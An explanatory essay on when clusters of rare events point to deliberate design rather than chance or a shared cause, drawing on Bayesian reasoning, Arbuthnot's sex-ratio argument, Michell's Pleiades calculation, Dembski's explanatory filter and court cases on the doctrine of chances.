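# Whether clustered improbable events count as evidence of deliberate design

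## Clusters, base rates and likelihood ratios

A cluster is a set of rare events of the same kind that occur closer together in time or place, or more often to one person, than expected, such as a run of unexplained deaths on one hospital ward or two jackpots within four months for the same lottery player. People who notice a cluster often suspect that someone intended it, and they are sometimes right. The doctors who first raised concerns about Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted of 15 murders in 2000, had noticed how many of his patients were dying. But the suspicion can also be badly wrong. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, compares Shipman's case with that of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was convicted of murder, partly on statistical evidence about the deaths during her shifts,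 and acquitted years later. Statisticians, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have all studied when this suspicion is reasonable, and a few terms from probability theory are enough to state most of their disagreements.

### Chance, shared cause and design

A cluster of rare events may be due to chance, a shared cause, or deliberate design. On the chance hypothesis, the events arose separately, at their ordinary rates, and happened to fall close together. On the shared-cause hypothesis, one unintended factor, such as a faulty part or a changed procedure, produced several of the events. On the design hypothesis, an agent brought the events about on purpose.

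Intent separates design from a shared cause. A nurse who misreads the same dosing chart every night might cause a string of deaths, but she would count as a shared cause because she did not mean to harm anyone.

Shared causes are easy to miss. Green and colleagues describe a cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward in Toronto that first drew suspicion onto a nurse. New latex products in the feeding tubes and bottles were later found to be a possible cause. An apparent rise in deaths on a neonatal ward in England led to similar suspicions, until a medical statistician dated the rise and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the supplier of milk formula had changed. In both places, the people who thought there were too many deaths for chance may have been right. Their mistake was to move from rejecting chance to suspecting design, when a shared cause was also possible and the evidence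 against chance need not favour one over the other.

### Ten heads in a row

Suppose a barrel holds 10,000 coins, of which 9,999 are fair and one has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and, without showing both sides, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. Is it the double-headed coin? For now, let the double-headed coin stand for design, since somebody made it to always land heads, and let the fair coins stand for chance.

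The base rate is how often something occurs in the relevant population, regardless of the evidence in a particular case. Here it is 1 in 10,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor who, before reading any test results, considers how common each possible disorder is among people like the patient.

The joint probability of a set of events is the probability that all of them occur. A fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on each toss, so the joint probability of ten heads in ten tosses is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. For a double-headed coin, the joint probability is 1.

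Multiplying in this way is valid only because the tosses are conditionally independent, meaning that under a given hypothesis, learning that one event occurred does not change the probability of another. If the coin is fair, nine heads do not make a tenth more likely. But an onlooker who does not know which coin is in play should, after ten heads, put the probability of an eleventh at about 55% rather than 50%. When events are linked even under the chance hypothesis, multiplying their separate rates gives the wrong probability. Hart (2024), in *The Mathematics of Coincidence*, finds this mistake in the evidence against Sally Clark, an English mother whose conviction for murdering her two babies the courts eventually overturned.

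The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Ten heads in ten tosses have probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/1,024 if it is fair, so the ratio of the first to the second is 1,024, with each head contributing a factor of two.

Bayes' rule joins the likelihood ratio to the base rate. It is simplest in terms of odds. The prior odds are the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence, the posterior odds are the odds after it, and

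$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Written out in full, with D for the double-headed coin, F for a fair coin and E for the evidence, this is

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid F)},$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule needs no assumptions beyond the ordinary laws of probability. The probability that D and E are both true equals P(D) times P(E | D), and it also equals P(E) times P(D | E). The same goes for F. Divide the equation for D by the equation for F, and P(E) cancels.

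For the coin, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1,024 gives posterior odds of 1,024 to 9,999, or a little better than 1 to 10. Because the barrel holds only two kinds of coin, these odds convert directly into a probability of about 9% that the coin is double-headed. Ten more heads would raise that probability to about 99%.

| Heads in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin is double-headed |
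|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 45% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 62% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

We can check the formula by counting coins. If all 10,000 are tossed ten times each, about ten of the fair coins will land heads every time, and so will the double-headed one. About one in eleven of the coins that land all heads is therefore double-headed. With twenty tosses each, the expected number of fair coins that land all heads falls to about 0.01.

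Each head doubles the odds that the coin is double-headed, so the first is as much evidence as the tenth. Ten heads are strong evidence, but they don't overcome starting odds of 9,999 to 1 against. It takes fourteen heads before the coin is more likely than not to be double-headed.

Lawyers do not usually talk about evidence in terms of likelihood ratios. According to relative plausibility theory, judges and juries compare the plausibility of rival explanations. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that this does not really conflict with Bayes' rule. It relies on a theorem by Richard Cox, which shows that degrees of plausibility that meet some basic requirements of coherence can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations, given the evidence, is then their posterior odds. The theorem gives no reason to think that the hunches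 of actual jurors meet those requirements.

### Transposing the conditional

A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of landing heads ten times in a row, but the probability that the coin is fair after ten heads is about 91%. Confusing these two probabilities produces an error of more than a factor of 900.

Statisticians call this mistake transposing the conditional. Green and colleagues show how obvious it is with familiar subjects. The probability that an animal has four legs if it is a dog is not the probability that it is a dog if it has four legs. Most people who grew up in Peru speak Spanish, but most Spanish speakers did not grow up there. The mistake is much less obvious when an expert has just testified that a run of deaths would occur by chance only once in a million times. Listeners can easily take this to mean that there is a one in a million chance that the deaths were a coincidence.

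In court the same mistake goes by the name of the prosecutor's fallacy, a term that Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, traces to a 1987 article by Thompson and Schumann. Hart's example is a partial DNA profile that 1 person in 10,000 shares. It sounds damning. In a city of nine million people, however, about 900 will have it, and if there is nothing else to distinguish the suspect from the other 899, the probability of guilt is around 1 in 900. (This takes for granted that the culprit is one of the nine million.)

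Cuellar points out that the fallacy still occurs when experts report likelihood ratios. A listener hears "1,024" and mistakes it for the posterior odds, which it equals only if the prior odds were even. In the coin example, the listener would believe the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the coin is double-headed, when they are about 10 to 1 against it.

Cuellar works through a murder case, with the details altered, in which police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's backyard that was consistent with one missing from the victim's jacket. A shop employee had ordered five million such zippers for the state. Cuellar guesses that there were a hundred times as many zippers of other kinds, so a random tab would match about 1% of the time and the likelihood ratio is 101. But if the tab could equally well have been any tab in the state, the prior odds are 1 to 505 million and the posterior odds are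 1 to 5 million. These prior odds probably favour the defence too much, since the police presumably had some reason to search that backyard. Her guess cancels out of the posterior odds, because a higher number of other zippers would raise the likelihood ratio and lower the prior odds by the same factor. A larger likelihood ratio can therefore leave the posterior odds unchanged.

Many reports of clusters give a p-value instead of a likelihood ratio and prior odds. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the chance hypothesis is true. For ten heads out of ten, the p-value is 1 in 1,024, because no result is more extreme. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the official view of the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn that a p-value does not measure the probability that random chance alone produced the data.

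A p-value can also be low when the evidence proves the chance hypothesis true. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times and tails once. The p-value is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, which by the usual convention (anything under 5%) is statistically significant evidence against a fair coin. Yet the single tail proves that the coin is fair, since the only other coin in the barrel cannot land tails. The result was improbable under the chance hypothesis but impossible under the rival, and a p-value cannot show this because it is calculated from the chance hypothesis alone.

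### What is in the barrel

Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, use a different barrel, with one double-headed coin among a billion fair ones. Twenty heads still multiply the odds that the coin is double-headed by about a million, but it is almost certainly fair, at odds of about 950 to 1. If nobody knows how the coin was chosen, there are no prior odds and so no posterior probability to work out, but the likelihood ratio is still available. Halpern and Pucella therefore treat evidence as a function from a person's prior beliefs to posterior beliefs, so two people can agree entirely on the strength of the evidence and disagree about what probably happened. Cuellar similarly recommends that in court the expert report the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supply the prior odds.

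With real clusters, nobody has measured the base rate of design. How much this matters depends on the size of the likelihood ratio. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) reports a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> in favour of a secret code in one case, but cautions that a high ratio does not generally guarantee a high posterior probability. This is logically correct, but hardly anyone's prior odds against cheating are that long, and a sceptic would do better to ask whether the model that produced the figure is sound.

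The barrel example has also lacked a shared cause so far. Suppose that some double-headed coins come from a fault at the mint and others from a conjuror's workshop. Both kinds land heads every time, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no run of heads changes the odds between the mint and the conjuror. Bayes' rule in odds form works for any two hypotheses, as Green and colleagues note, even when they are not the only two possibilities. Twenty heads may well settle that the coin has two heads, but they leave open whether anybody intended it to. To decide that, an investigator needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as evidence that the person who tossed the coin had a large bet on heads.

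People hold roughly three views on what a cluster of improbable events shows. The first is that improbability itself points to design, so the less likely the events were to occur together by chance, the stronger the case for design. The second is that people should expect clusters by chance, because they could occur at so many times and places and in so many kinds of event. The third is that a cluster is evidence of design only to the extent that intent predicts it better than rival explanations do, including shared causes.

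## The argument that improbability itself points to design

In *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710), John Arbuthnot, a physician to Queen Anne, argued from London's christening records that a providential God exists. He had found that boys outnumbered girls in every one of the 82 years from 1629 to 1710. He reasoned that if chance governs births, the probability of more boys than girls in any one year is at most 1/2 (slightly less if the numbers can tie). The probability of this happening 82 years in a row is therefore at most (1/2)⁸², or about 1 in 4.8 × 10²⁴. Arbuthnot thought it highly probable that the same excess of boys occurs in every age and country, which would make the probability smaller than any fraction one could name. He concluded that it is "Art, not Chance, that governs".

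This is about as strong as an argument from improbability can be. The data were public, the calculation is correct, and a fair coin would not land heads 82 times in a row in any experiment people could carry out.

Besides arguing from improbability, Arbuthnot explained what the extra boys were for. He argued that men have to seek their food in danger and die from accidents more often than women, so slightly more boys than girls must be born if every woman is to find a husband of a suitable age. A God who wanted that result would produce a small excess of boys rather than girls, even though 82 years of either would be equally improbable if each year were a fair coin toss.

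### Bernoulli's die with 35 faces

Arbuthnot's second argument was that the numbers of boys and girls born each year were too close to be due to chance. An exact tie becomes less likely as the number of births grows. Even ten coins split five and five in only 252 of 1,024 possible outcomes. He admitted that London's births were only roughly equal, but thought that chance would sometimes have produced a very lopsided year.

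The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli disputed this argument when he visited London in 1712. In the *Correspondence of N. Bernoulli with W. 's Gravesande Regarding Divine Providence*, he points out that when thousands of coins are tossed, nearly half will almost certainly land heads, so it would take a miracle to produce a year with a very uneven split.

Nicholas Bernoulli made the point precise in letters to the French mathematician Montmort, which appear in *Correspondence of Nicholas Bernoulli and Montmort on Divine Providence*. Suppose that London has 14,000 births a year, and that the sex of each child is decided by rolling a 35-sided die with 18 white faces for a boy and 17 black faces for a girl. On average this gives 7,200 boys and 6,800 girls. The sexes came closest to equality in 1703, which had 7,037 boys when scaled to 14,000 births, 163 fewer than the average. Bernoulli showed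 that the odds are at least 43 to 1 that the number of boys in a given year will be within 163 of 7,200.

The same die accounts for the run of 82 years. In a year with 14,000 births, it gives an average surplus of 400 boys, much larger than the usual variation from year to year, so boys outnumber girls more than 99.9% of the time. London had far fewer christenings in the middle of the seventeenth century, which makes it more likely that girls outnumber boys in some years. Even so, if the die is rolled as many times each year as there are christenings in Arbuthnot's table, the probability that boys outnumber girls in all 82 years is nearly 80%. Raising the chance of a boy from 50% to about 51.4% is enough to make an astronomically improbable run likely.

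Arbuthnot had therefore refuted the hypothesis that boys and girls are equally likely. Bernoulli agreed that the run shows that a birth in London is more likely to be a boy, and added that he had never denied that this was an effect of Providence.

His correspondent Willem 's Gravesande, a Dutch natural philosopher, did not think this was enough. He argued that chance cannot favour one sex over the other, so an intelligent being must have made boys more probable, either by intervening at each birth or by establishing a law at the beginning. He thought Arbuthnot had meant the second.

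But chance outcomes need not be equally probable. A coin bent by accident still favours one side. Once the defender of design says that God works through a law that makes boys slightly more probable, the run of 82 years no longer supports design. The run is exactly as probable if the 18 to 17 ratio has an unintended biological cause as it is if God chose the ratio. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1, as it was for the double-headed coins from the mint and the conjuror.

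The usefulness of the sex ratio at birth is a better argument for design than the number of consecutive years in which more boys than girls were born, and for a long time there was no good alternative explanation for it. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher gave one based on natural selection. When one sex is scarce, parents who tend to have children of that sex will have more grandchildren, so selection pushes parents towards spending equally on sons and daughters. If more boys die while their parents are still raising them, equal spending leads to a small excess of boys at birth, much the same excess that Arbuthnot expected from a benevolent creator.

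Bernoulli's assumption that the chance of a male birth was constant did not fit the records perfectly either. He counted 11 years in which the number of boys was above his upper limit of 7,363, and put the odds against so many at more than 226 to 1, which considerably understated them. If the odds are 43 to 1 against a given year falling outside the limits, the odds against 11 such years in 82 are about 400,000 to 1.

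The records are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than constant, independent rates would produce. *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio* suggests that epidemics are the likely reason, and notes that the historian Anders Hald blamed errors in the data. Nobody seems to have proposed that Providence intervened in those 11 years. When one chance hypothesis failed, people looked for a better one, and Arbuthnot could have done the same.

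### Michell and the Pleiades

Half a century later, the English clergyman John Michell applied the same kind of reasoning to the stars. In *An Inquiry into the Probable Parallax, and Magnitude of the Fixed Stars* (1767), he asked how likely it was that randomly scattered stars would lie as close together as the six brightest Pleiades do.

He supposed that about 1,500 stars in the whole sky were at least as bright as the faintest of the six. For each of the five stars other than Maia, he then calculated the probability that at least one of the 1,500 would fall as close to Maia as that star does. For Taygeta, which is 11 minutes of arc away (about a third of the width of the full moon), the probability is 0.4%. For Atlas, at 49 minutes, it is 7%. Multiplying all five probabilities gives about 1 in 745 million. But such a group could have formed around any of the 1,500 stars, so he adjusted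 for this, which raised the probability to 1 in 496,000.

That last step is a search correction, which allows for all the places where someone could have noticed a cluster. Arbuthnot did not make one, but the probability he calculated was so small that a correction would hardly have mattered.

Michell said his argument infers "either design, or some general law", and he suggested gravity as the law. But he treated the odds against random scattering producing such a cluster as the odds against the stars having been scattered at random, an error known as transposing the conditional. The error did little harm, because astronomers already knew that gravity holds the solar system together, and the prior odds that it also holds some stars together were far better than 1 to 496,000.

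Michell's arithmetic was also wrong, and his errors mostly weakened his own case. Hughes and Cartwright (2007), in *John Michell, the Pleiades, and Odds of 496,000 to 1*, explain that he used only the distances from Maia and so ignored how close the other five stars must be to one another. They get odds of 26 million to 1 against such a group using his figure of 1,500 stars, and about 2 billion to 1 using a modern count of 720.

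A simpler calculation in the same paper held up less well. Michell assumed that about 230 stars were as bright as the two in Beta Capricorni, and put the odds against a chance pairing that close at 80 to 1. But one of the two is very faint, and thousands of stars are at least as bright. Using modern counts, Hughes and Cartwright put the probability of such a chance pairing at 21%. The two stars are nonetheless a true pair, in a system with eight known components. Nearby Alpha Capricorni looks more obviously double to the naked eye, but its two stars only appear close because they lie in nearly the same direction from Earth.

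In November 1850, the Scottish physicist James David Forbes found Herschel's arguments about Michell unconvincing and planned a paper on the problems, according to the Royal Society's summary of *Copy letter, from James David Forbes to Sir John Herschel*. *Notes on the Theory of Probabilities* (1860), by the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, reports two of Forbes's objections. Forbes had scattered paint from a brush onto a wall and found many double and triple spots, although nobody had arranged them. He also remarked that a random scattering of stars would not be uniform.

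Newcomb agreed with the second point and worked out what a random scattering would look like. If 1,500 stars fall independently into 1,500 equal patches of sky, about 552 patches will have no star, another 552 will have one, 276 will have two, 92 will have three and 23 will have four. Around one patch will have six. But each patch covers 27 square degrees, and the Pleiades fit into roughly one. If the sky is divided into square degrees instead, the probability that any of them contains six of the 1,500 stars is about 1 in 8 million.

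Newcomb suspected that some drops of paint had broken up after leaving the brush. The positions of the spots in a group would then have a common cause, which is all he thought the calculation showed about the Pleiades. Forbes may therefore not have scattered the spots at random, although he thought he had. Newcomb suggested a cleaner experiment, in which the reader colours a hundred grains in a pint of rice black and stirs until six or eight of them form a group by themselves. He expected the reader to give up before that happened.

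Astronomers later found direct evidence that Michell was right. As Hughes and Cartwright recount, William Herschel catalogued 269 double stars in 1782 and another 434 in 1785, and by 1803 he could show that many of the pairs were bound by gravity. The Pleiades are also a physical group.

Michell succeeded because he was testing a definite hypothesis, that the stars are scattered independently over the whole sky, and because gravity made close groups much more probable than that hypothesis did. His calculation did not involve anyone's intentions, and the figure of 1 in 496,000 would have been the same if a creator had placed the six stars by hand. Observations of orbits favoured gravity over a creator who merely liked to see stars in groups, because stars held together by gravity should orbit one another, while such a creator could have left them still. The crowding of the Pleiades is also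 no evidence that God made the law of gravity, though someone may still believe it.

### Dembski's procedure

Laws of nature can produce improbable-looking patterns without any purpose, so a modern defender of this view needs a way to rule out laws as the explanation. William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher who became a leading advocate of intelligent design, set out to provide one. In *Reviving the Argument from Design* (1991), he says that an effective argument must show both that a designer explains the order in nature and that explanations without a designer are inadequate.

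He also discusses an objection from David Hume, who imagined a finite number of particles shuffling for eternity and passing through every possible arrangement. In modern terms, an event with probability *p* becomes likely after around 1/*p* independent opportunities to occur, so a one-in-a-million event is unsurprising after a million chances.

Dembski answered in his book *The Design Inference* (1998) with a procedure he called the explanatory filter. Its steps are as follows.

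1. Ask whether some law made the event highly probable. If so, attribute it to the law.
2. If not, ask how improbable the event was under the relevant chance hypotheses. If its probability was above a fixed bound, attribute it to chance.
3. If its probability was below the bound, ask whether it fits an independently specified pattern. If it does, infer design. If it does not, attribute it to chance after all.

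Dembski meant the bound to answer Hume's objection. He multiplied 10⁸⁰ elementary particles by 10⁴⁵ changes of state per second for each particle, and by 10²⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, to get 10¹⁵⁰ opportunities for anything to happen. He set the universal bound at half of 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, so that an event that improbable would probably not occur even with all of those opportunities. About 500 heads in a row would be improbable enough. Arbuthnot's 82 years would be far too probable to qualify, as would almost all clusters that reach a court or a hospital inquiry, but Dembski allowed a less demanding bound where there are fewer relevant opportunities.

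The argument requires specification as well as improbability because any particular sequence of 500 coin tosses has a probability below the universal bound. Without another condition, everyone who tossed a coin 500 times would have to infer design. In Dembski's analogy, an archer shows skill by hitting a target that was already on the wall, not by shooting first and painting a target around the arrow.

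In the 1998 version, a pattern counts only if an investigator can construct it from background knowledge that is conditionally independent of the event, given the chance hypothesis. The pattern does not have to be written down before the event.

Dembski's main example is Nicholas Caputo, a county clerk in New Jersey who was responsible for drawing lots to decide which party came first on the ballot paper. Caputo was a Democrat, and the Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. If the draws were fair, the chance of a result at least that favourable to them would be about 1 in 50 billion. Any exact sequence of 41 draws, including an unremarkable one, is even less probable, at about 1 in 2 trillion. Caputo's results are suspicious because anyone who knew his party could have described the pattern without seeing them.

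### Can design win by elimination?

The philosophers Branden Fitelson, Christopher Stephens and Elliott Sober objected to the whole procedure in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999). Dembski reaches design by striking out law and chance, so the design hypothesis never has to predict anything. They argued that nobody can accept a hypothesis on this basis. A low probability is not enough to reject chance, because true hypotheses often make the evidence improbable, and the design hypothesis might make it more improbable still. To know whether it does, one has to say something about what the designer wanted and was able to do. (Sober's own view is that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.)

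The Caputo case supports the objection that the filter ignores what a suspected designer would have wanted. Suppose that Republicans had come first on the ballot 40 times out of 41. Under a fair draw, this result would be exactly as improbable as the actual one and just as easy to specify, but it would look much less like cheating by Caputo, a Democrat, because he would have wanted his own party to come first.

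Elimination also requires the investigator to rule out every law and every chance hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. Shared causes make this particularly difficult because they can fall under either of the first two steps, law or chance. A fault that always produces the event counts as law, but a contaminated milk formula that kills one baby in fifty counts as chance, with unequal odds of the kind Bernoulli proposed. Someone who considered only equal odds would have attributed London's births to design.

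Dembski replied in *No Free Lunch* (2002) that no scientist can rule out explanations nobody has imagined, so a design inference is no worse than other science if it remains open to correction. He also pointed out that people recognise artefacts without knowing what their makers wanted. This is true up to a point, but archaeologists who find an unfamiliar tool know a lot about what people need and what their hands can do.

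Dembski's most interesting reply is that it is too easy to invent a hypothesis with a high likelihood. For any sequence of 41 draws, someone can propose that the clerk intended exactly that sequence. This hypothesis gives the results a probability of 1, which is about 2 trillion times their probability under a fair draw. Dembski concluded that even people who compare hypotheses need specification to determine which features of the evidence to compare.

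The prior odds remove much of this problem. If a cheat with no known motive is equally likely to want any of the 2 trillion sequences, the hypothesis that the cheat wanted a particular one gets one part in 2 trillion of the prior probability of cheating. This exactly cancels the gain from choosing a hypothesis to fit the observed sequence. The hypothesis that the cheat favoured their own party keeps most of its advantage because it is not an arbitrary choice from 2 trillion.

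The second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), which Dembski wrote with the computer scientist Winston Ewert, bases specification on short descriptions instead. "All heads" describes 500 tosses in a couple of words, whereas a typical sequence has no description much shorter than the sequence itself. The idea leads to a score, in bits:

$$S(E) = -\log_2 P(E \mid \text{chance}) - K(E),$$

where *K(E)* is the length of the shortest description of the outcome *E*. If "all heads" takes 40 bits to encode, 500 heads score 460. A typical sequence scores about zero, since it is just as improbable but takes about 500 bits to describe.

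High scores deserve to be taken seriously because chance rarely produces them. An outcome that scores at least *k* has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2⁻ᴷ under the chance hypothesis. If no description in the code is the beginning of another, the values of 2⁻ᴷ for all possible outcomes add up to at most 1, so the probability that chance will produce any outcome scoring *k* or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. In effect, subtracting the length of the description corrects for searching through all the patterns that someone might have noticed.

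This tests the stated chance hypothesis better than improbability alone does. But Fitelson, Stephens and Sober's objection still applies, because a high score gives no reason to prefer a designer to an unintended cause that produces simple patterns.

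## The legal argument that repeated accidents suggest intent

Lawyers call the argument from improbability the doctrine of chances. When a defendant says that a death or a fire was an accident, the doctrine allows the jury to hear about other, similar misfortunes, on the ground that an innocent person would be unlikely to suffer so many.

Prosecutors need the doctrine because courts would otherwise exclude evidence of the other misfortunes. A prosecutor may not use a defendant's other crimes to argue that he is the sort of person who would commit this one, but may use them for another purpose, such as showing that a death was no accident. In *Rex v. Smith*, Lord Reading (1915) took this rule from an earlier case about a couple who looked after babies for money and had buried several in their gardens. Federal Rule of Evidence 404(b) makes much the same distinction in the United States, and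 most states have copied it.

### Three drownings and nine children

George Joseph Smith married Bessie Mundy, Alice Burnham and Margaret Lofty, and each drowned in a bath between 1912 and 1914. They were three of his eight brides, according to *The Brides in the Bath* (Brooke, 2016). Smith called the drownings a "phenomenal coincidence" (Mental Floss, *The ‘Brides in the Bath’ Murders That Shocked Edwardian London*).

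The physical evidence did little to contradict Smith. The authorities exhumed Burnham and Lofty. According to HeinOnline, a legal database, both seemed to have been healthy, and the pathologist found no poison and only some superficial bruises on Lofty's arm. Prosecutors tried Smith for Mundy's murder alone, but the jury heard about all three deaths and convicted him. Lord Reading's court dismissed his appeal, and he was hanged in August 1915.

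The timing of the deaths was at least as damaging to Smith as the rarity of drowning in a bath. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *R v Smith (“Brides in the Bath case”)* notes that the women died soon after marrying him and making financial arrangements that would benefit him if they died. We would expect this timing if Smith married the women for money and then killed them, but not if they drowned by accident.

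In *Admitting Evidence of an Accused’s Uncharged Misconduct*, Imwinkelried (2021) counts *United States v. Woods* (1973) among the leading American cases. Martha Woods stood trial for murdering Paul, her eight-month-old foster son, who had stopped breathing and turned blue several times before he died. A pathologist thought it 75% likely that someone had killed him. The jury also heard that over about 25 years, nine children she cared for or had access to had suffered at least 20 such episodes, and that seven had died.

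A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, which is too low to convict anyone. To bring it to 99%, the evidence about the other children would need a likelihood ratio of 33. That does not seem much to ask of so many episodes, provided that they had no shared cause. Some of the children were Woods's own and others were not, so an inherited disease was a poor explanation for all of them. (It was a more serious possibility in Sally Clark's case, where both babies were hers.)

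The classic statement of the doctrine comes from John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence law. He imagined two men, A and B, out hunting. If a bullet from B's gun whistles past A's head, A will accept that B tripped or aimed badly. If it happens again, and on a third occasion the bullet hits A, he will immediately infer that B meant to shoot him. Wigmore reasoned that an accident might well explain one shot but becomes a less likely explanation with each repetition.

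However, B could be a terrible shot or have a gun with bent sights, and either would make three stray bullets much less surprising. Wigmore's example is persuasive partly because most people would stop shooting after nearly killing a friend by accident.

### Four fires in eight weeks

Imwinkelried divides the inference into steps. The court estimates how often innocent people suffer events of this kind and compares that rate with the number the defendant has suffered. If the defendant has suffered far more than an innocent person would be expected to, the jury may conclude that at least one of the events resulted from a crime.

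The estimate depends heavily on which innocent people the court considers. Mark Vuley rented a house in Colchester, Vermont, that had four fires between late November 2008 and mid-January 2009. One destroyed the garage while he was, by his own account, watching Kiss videos and "getting loaded". Another started in a very full clothes dryer on Christmas Day. A third started among some lumber on the porch where he and his wife smoked, and the last burned down the house while he was alone inside. He cut his hands breaking a window to get out.

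The local fire department responded to ten fires in those two calendar years, four of them at Vuley's home. If it covered 5,000 homes, which is a guess, the other six fires imply that any one home had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of a fire in a given eight weeks. The probability of four separate fires would then be about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷. The fire chief told the jury much the same thing: "One fire, completely believable. Two fires, wicked bad luck. Three fires, no way."

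This refutes only the hypothesis that Vuley's home caught fire at the same rate as everyone else's. He had been drinking heavily before each fire and smoked about a pack a day. In a household so careless that it averages an accidental fire every four weeks, the probability of exactly four in eight weeks is 9%. Such households must be extremely rare, but so are people who repeatedly set fire to their own homes for no apparent reason. The family's insurance paid out on two of the fires, but Vuley's wife insisted that he did not know about the policy, and the State dropped its insurance charges. Drunken carelessness would be a shared cause of the fires, and their number does little to distinguish it from arson.

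### At least one, but which?

Even if investigators rule out carelessness, the jury still has to decide about each fire separately, and the number of fires supports only the conclusion that at least one was deliberate. If each of four fires has an even chance of being arson, and the fires are unconnected, the probability that all four were accidents is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The probability that at least one was arson is therefore about 94%, but the probability for any particular fire is still 50%.

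This problem decided *State of Oregon v. Homer Lee Jackson III* (2021). Prosecutors accused Jackson of murdering four young women and girls, all engaged in prostitution, in Portland between 1983 and 1993. Investigators had found DNA that matched his, or was consistent with it, at all four scenes. For the DNA on a cigarette butt and under one victim's fingernails, the odds of a match with someone else were below 1 in 10 billion. The DNA from a bite mark was much weaker evidence, because about 1 in 3,900 men would match it.

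The State expected Jackson to argue that his DNA could have reached a scene innocently, most likely because he often employed prostitutes. The State wanted the jury in each trial to hear about all four scenes, since nobody would be that unlucky four times. A criminologist testified that the chance of a man's DNA being at such a scene innocently depends on how often he pays for sex, so the average man was the wrong comparison here too.

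The Oregon Supreme Court kept evidence from the other scenes out of each trial. It assumed that chance was unlikely to explain all four traces, but held that this does not make chance any less likely to explain one of them. The court wrote that the doctrine by itself "never changes the underlying odds with which we started."

Vermont's Supreme Court had taken a different view in Vuley's appeal. In *Vermont v. Vuley* (2013), Justice Dooley wrote that ten heads in a row from a coin are some evidence that the second toss was unfair, because whatever was wrong with the coin or the person tossing it probably affected that toss too.

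Both courts can be right, depending on how the tosses are connected. In the barrel example, if all ten heads came from the same coin, there is a 9% chance that the coin is double-headed, and therefore a 9% chance that the second toss used a double-headed coin. But if somebody draws a fresh coin for every toss and puts it back afterwards, the other nine heads are no evidence about the coin used for the second, and the probability that it was double-headed is only 0.02%.

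A defendant is more like the single coin. A man who has killed three women is more likely than other men to have killed a fourth in similar circumstances. The Oregon judges did not deny this, but they held that the State could not use the whole group of deaths to prove one murder without relying on that inference, which the rule against character evidence forbids.

### The dispute over character

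The likelihood ratio shows what is at issue. With O for the other fires, their weight as evidence about the fire in the charge is

$$\frac{P(O \mid \text{the charged fire was deliberate})}{P(O \mid \text{the charged fire was an accident})}.$$

If people who set one fire were no more likely than anyone else to set others, this ratio would be 1, and the other fires would be irrelevant to the charge.

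Rothstein (2015), in *Comment*, argues on similar grounds that the doctrine always depends on a propensity to repeat the crime. He was replying to Sean Sullivan, another legal scholar, who holds that prosecutors can offer such evidence without reasoning about propensity. Imwinkelried agrees with Sullivan, arguing that the inference comes from the objective improbability of so many similar events and that jurors never have to ask what kind of person the defendant is.

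Imwinkelried supports this by appealing to the rule's purpose. Jurors who think about a defendant's character may punish him for who he is, or overestimate how well character predicts what someone did on one occasion. Asking whether three drownings could all be accidents is less likely to lead to either mistake. This is a good reason to treat the evidence more leniently, but it doesn't answer Rothstein. Imwinkelried accepts that improbability alone shows only that at least one of the events was not an accident, and a jury needs more than that to convict on a particular charge.

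Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "character". Rothstein does not think the rule should exclude every kind of propensity. In a separate opinion in the Jackson case, Justice Garrett quotes Rothstein's distinction between a general tendency with a moral quality, such as dishonesty or violence, and a tendency to do one particular thing in one particular way. Courts already admit evidence of the second kind when a criminal has a distinctive method. Smith's method of marrying women, arranging to profit from their deaths and drowning them in the bath was highly distinctive, so his jury could have heard the same evidence even if Rothstein is right.

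The claim that no character reasoning is involved implies that weak evidence of earlier acts can be easier to admit than strong evidence. In a Michigan arson case, the defendant had been associated with four earlier home and vehicle fires, all of which led to insurance claims. The lower court thought the lack of direct evidence that he had set them was a reason not to tell the jury about them. The Michigan Supreme Court (2010) thought it was a reason to tell the jury, since jurors would be less inclined to think badly of him. But the Oregon judges pointed out that if Jackson had confessed to three of the murders, the State could not have used the confession to prove the fourth. It would be strange if weaker evidence of the same three murders were admissible for that purpose.

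Oregon's courts had also been applying the doctrine to cases that did not involve repeated accidents. In a case decided in 1986, a man said he had shot his wife by accident, and the state's Supreme Court let the jury hear that he had assaulted his previous wife with a gun. He did not dispute the assault, so there was only one supposed accident and no coincidence to explain. In 2021 the court recognised that this had been character reasoning.

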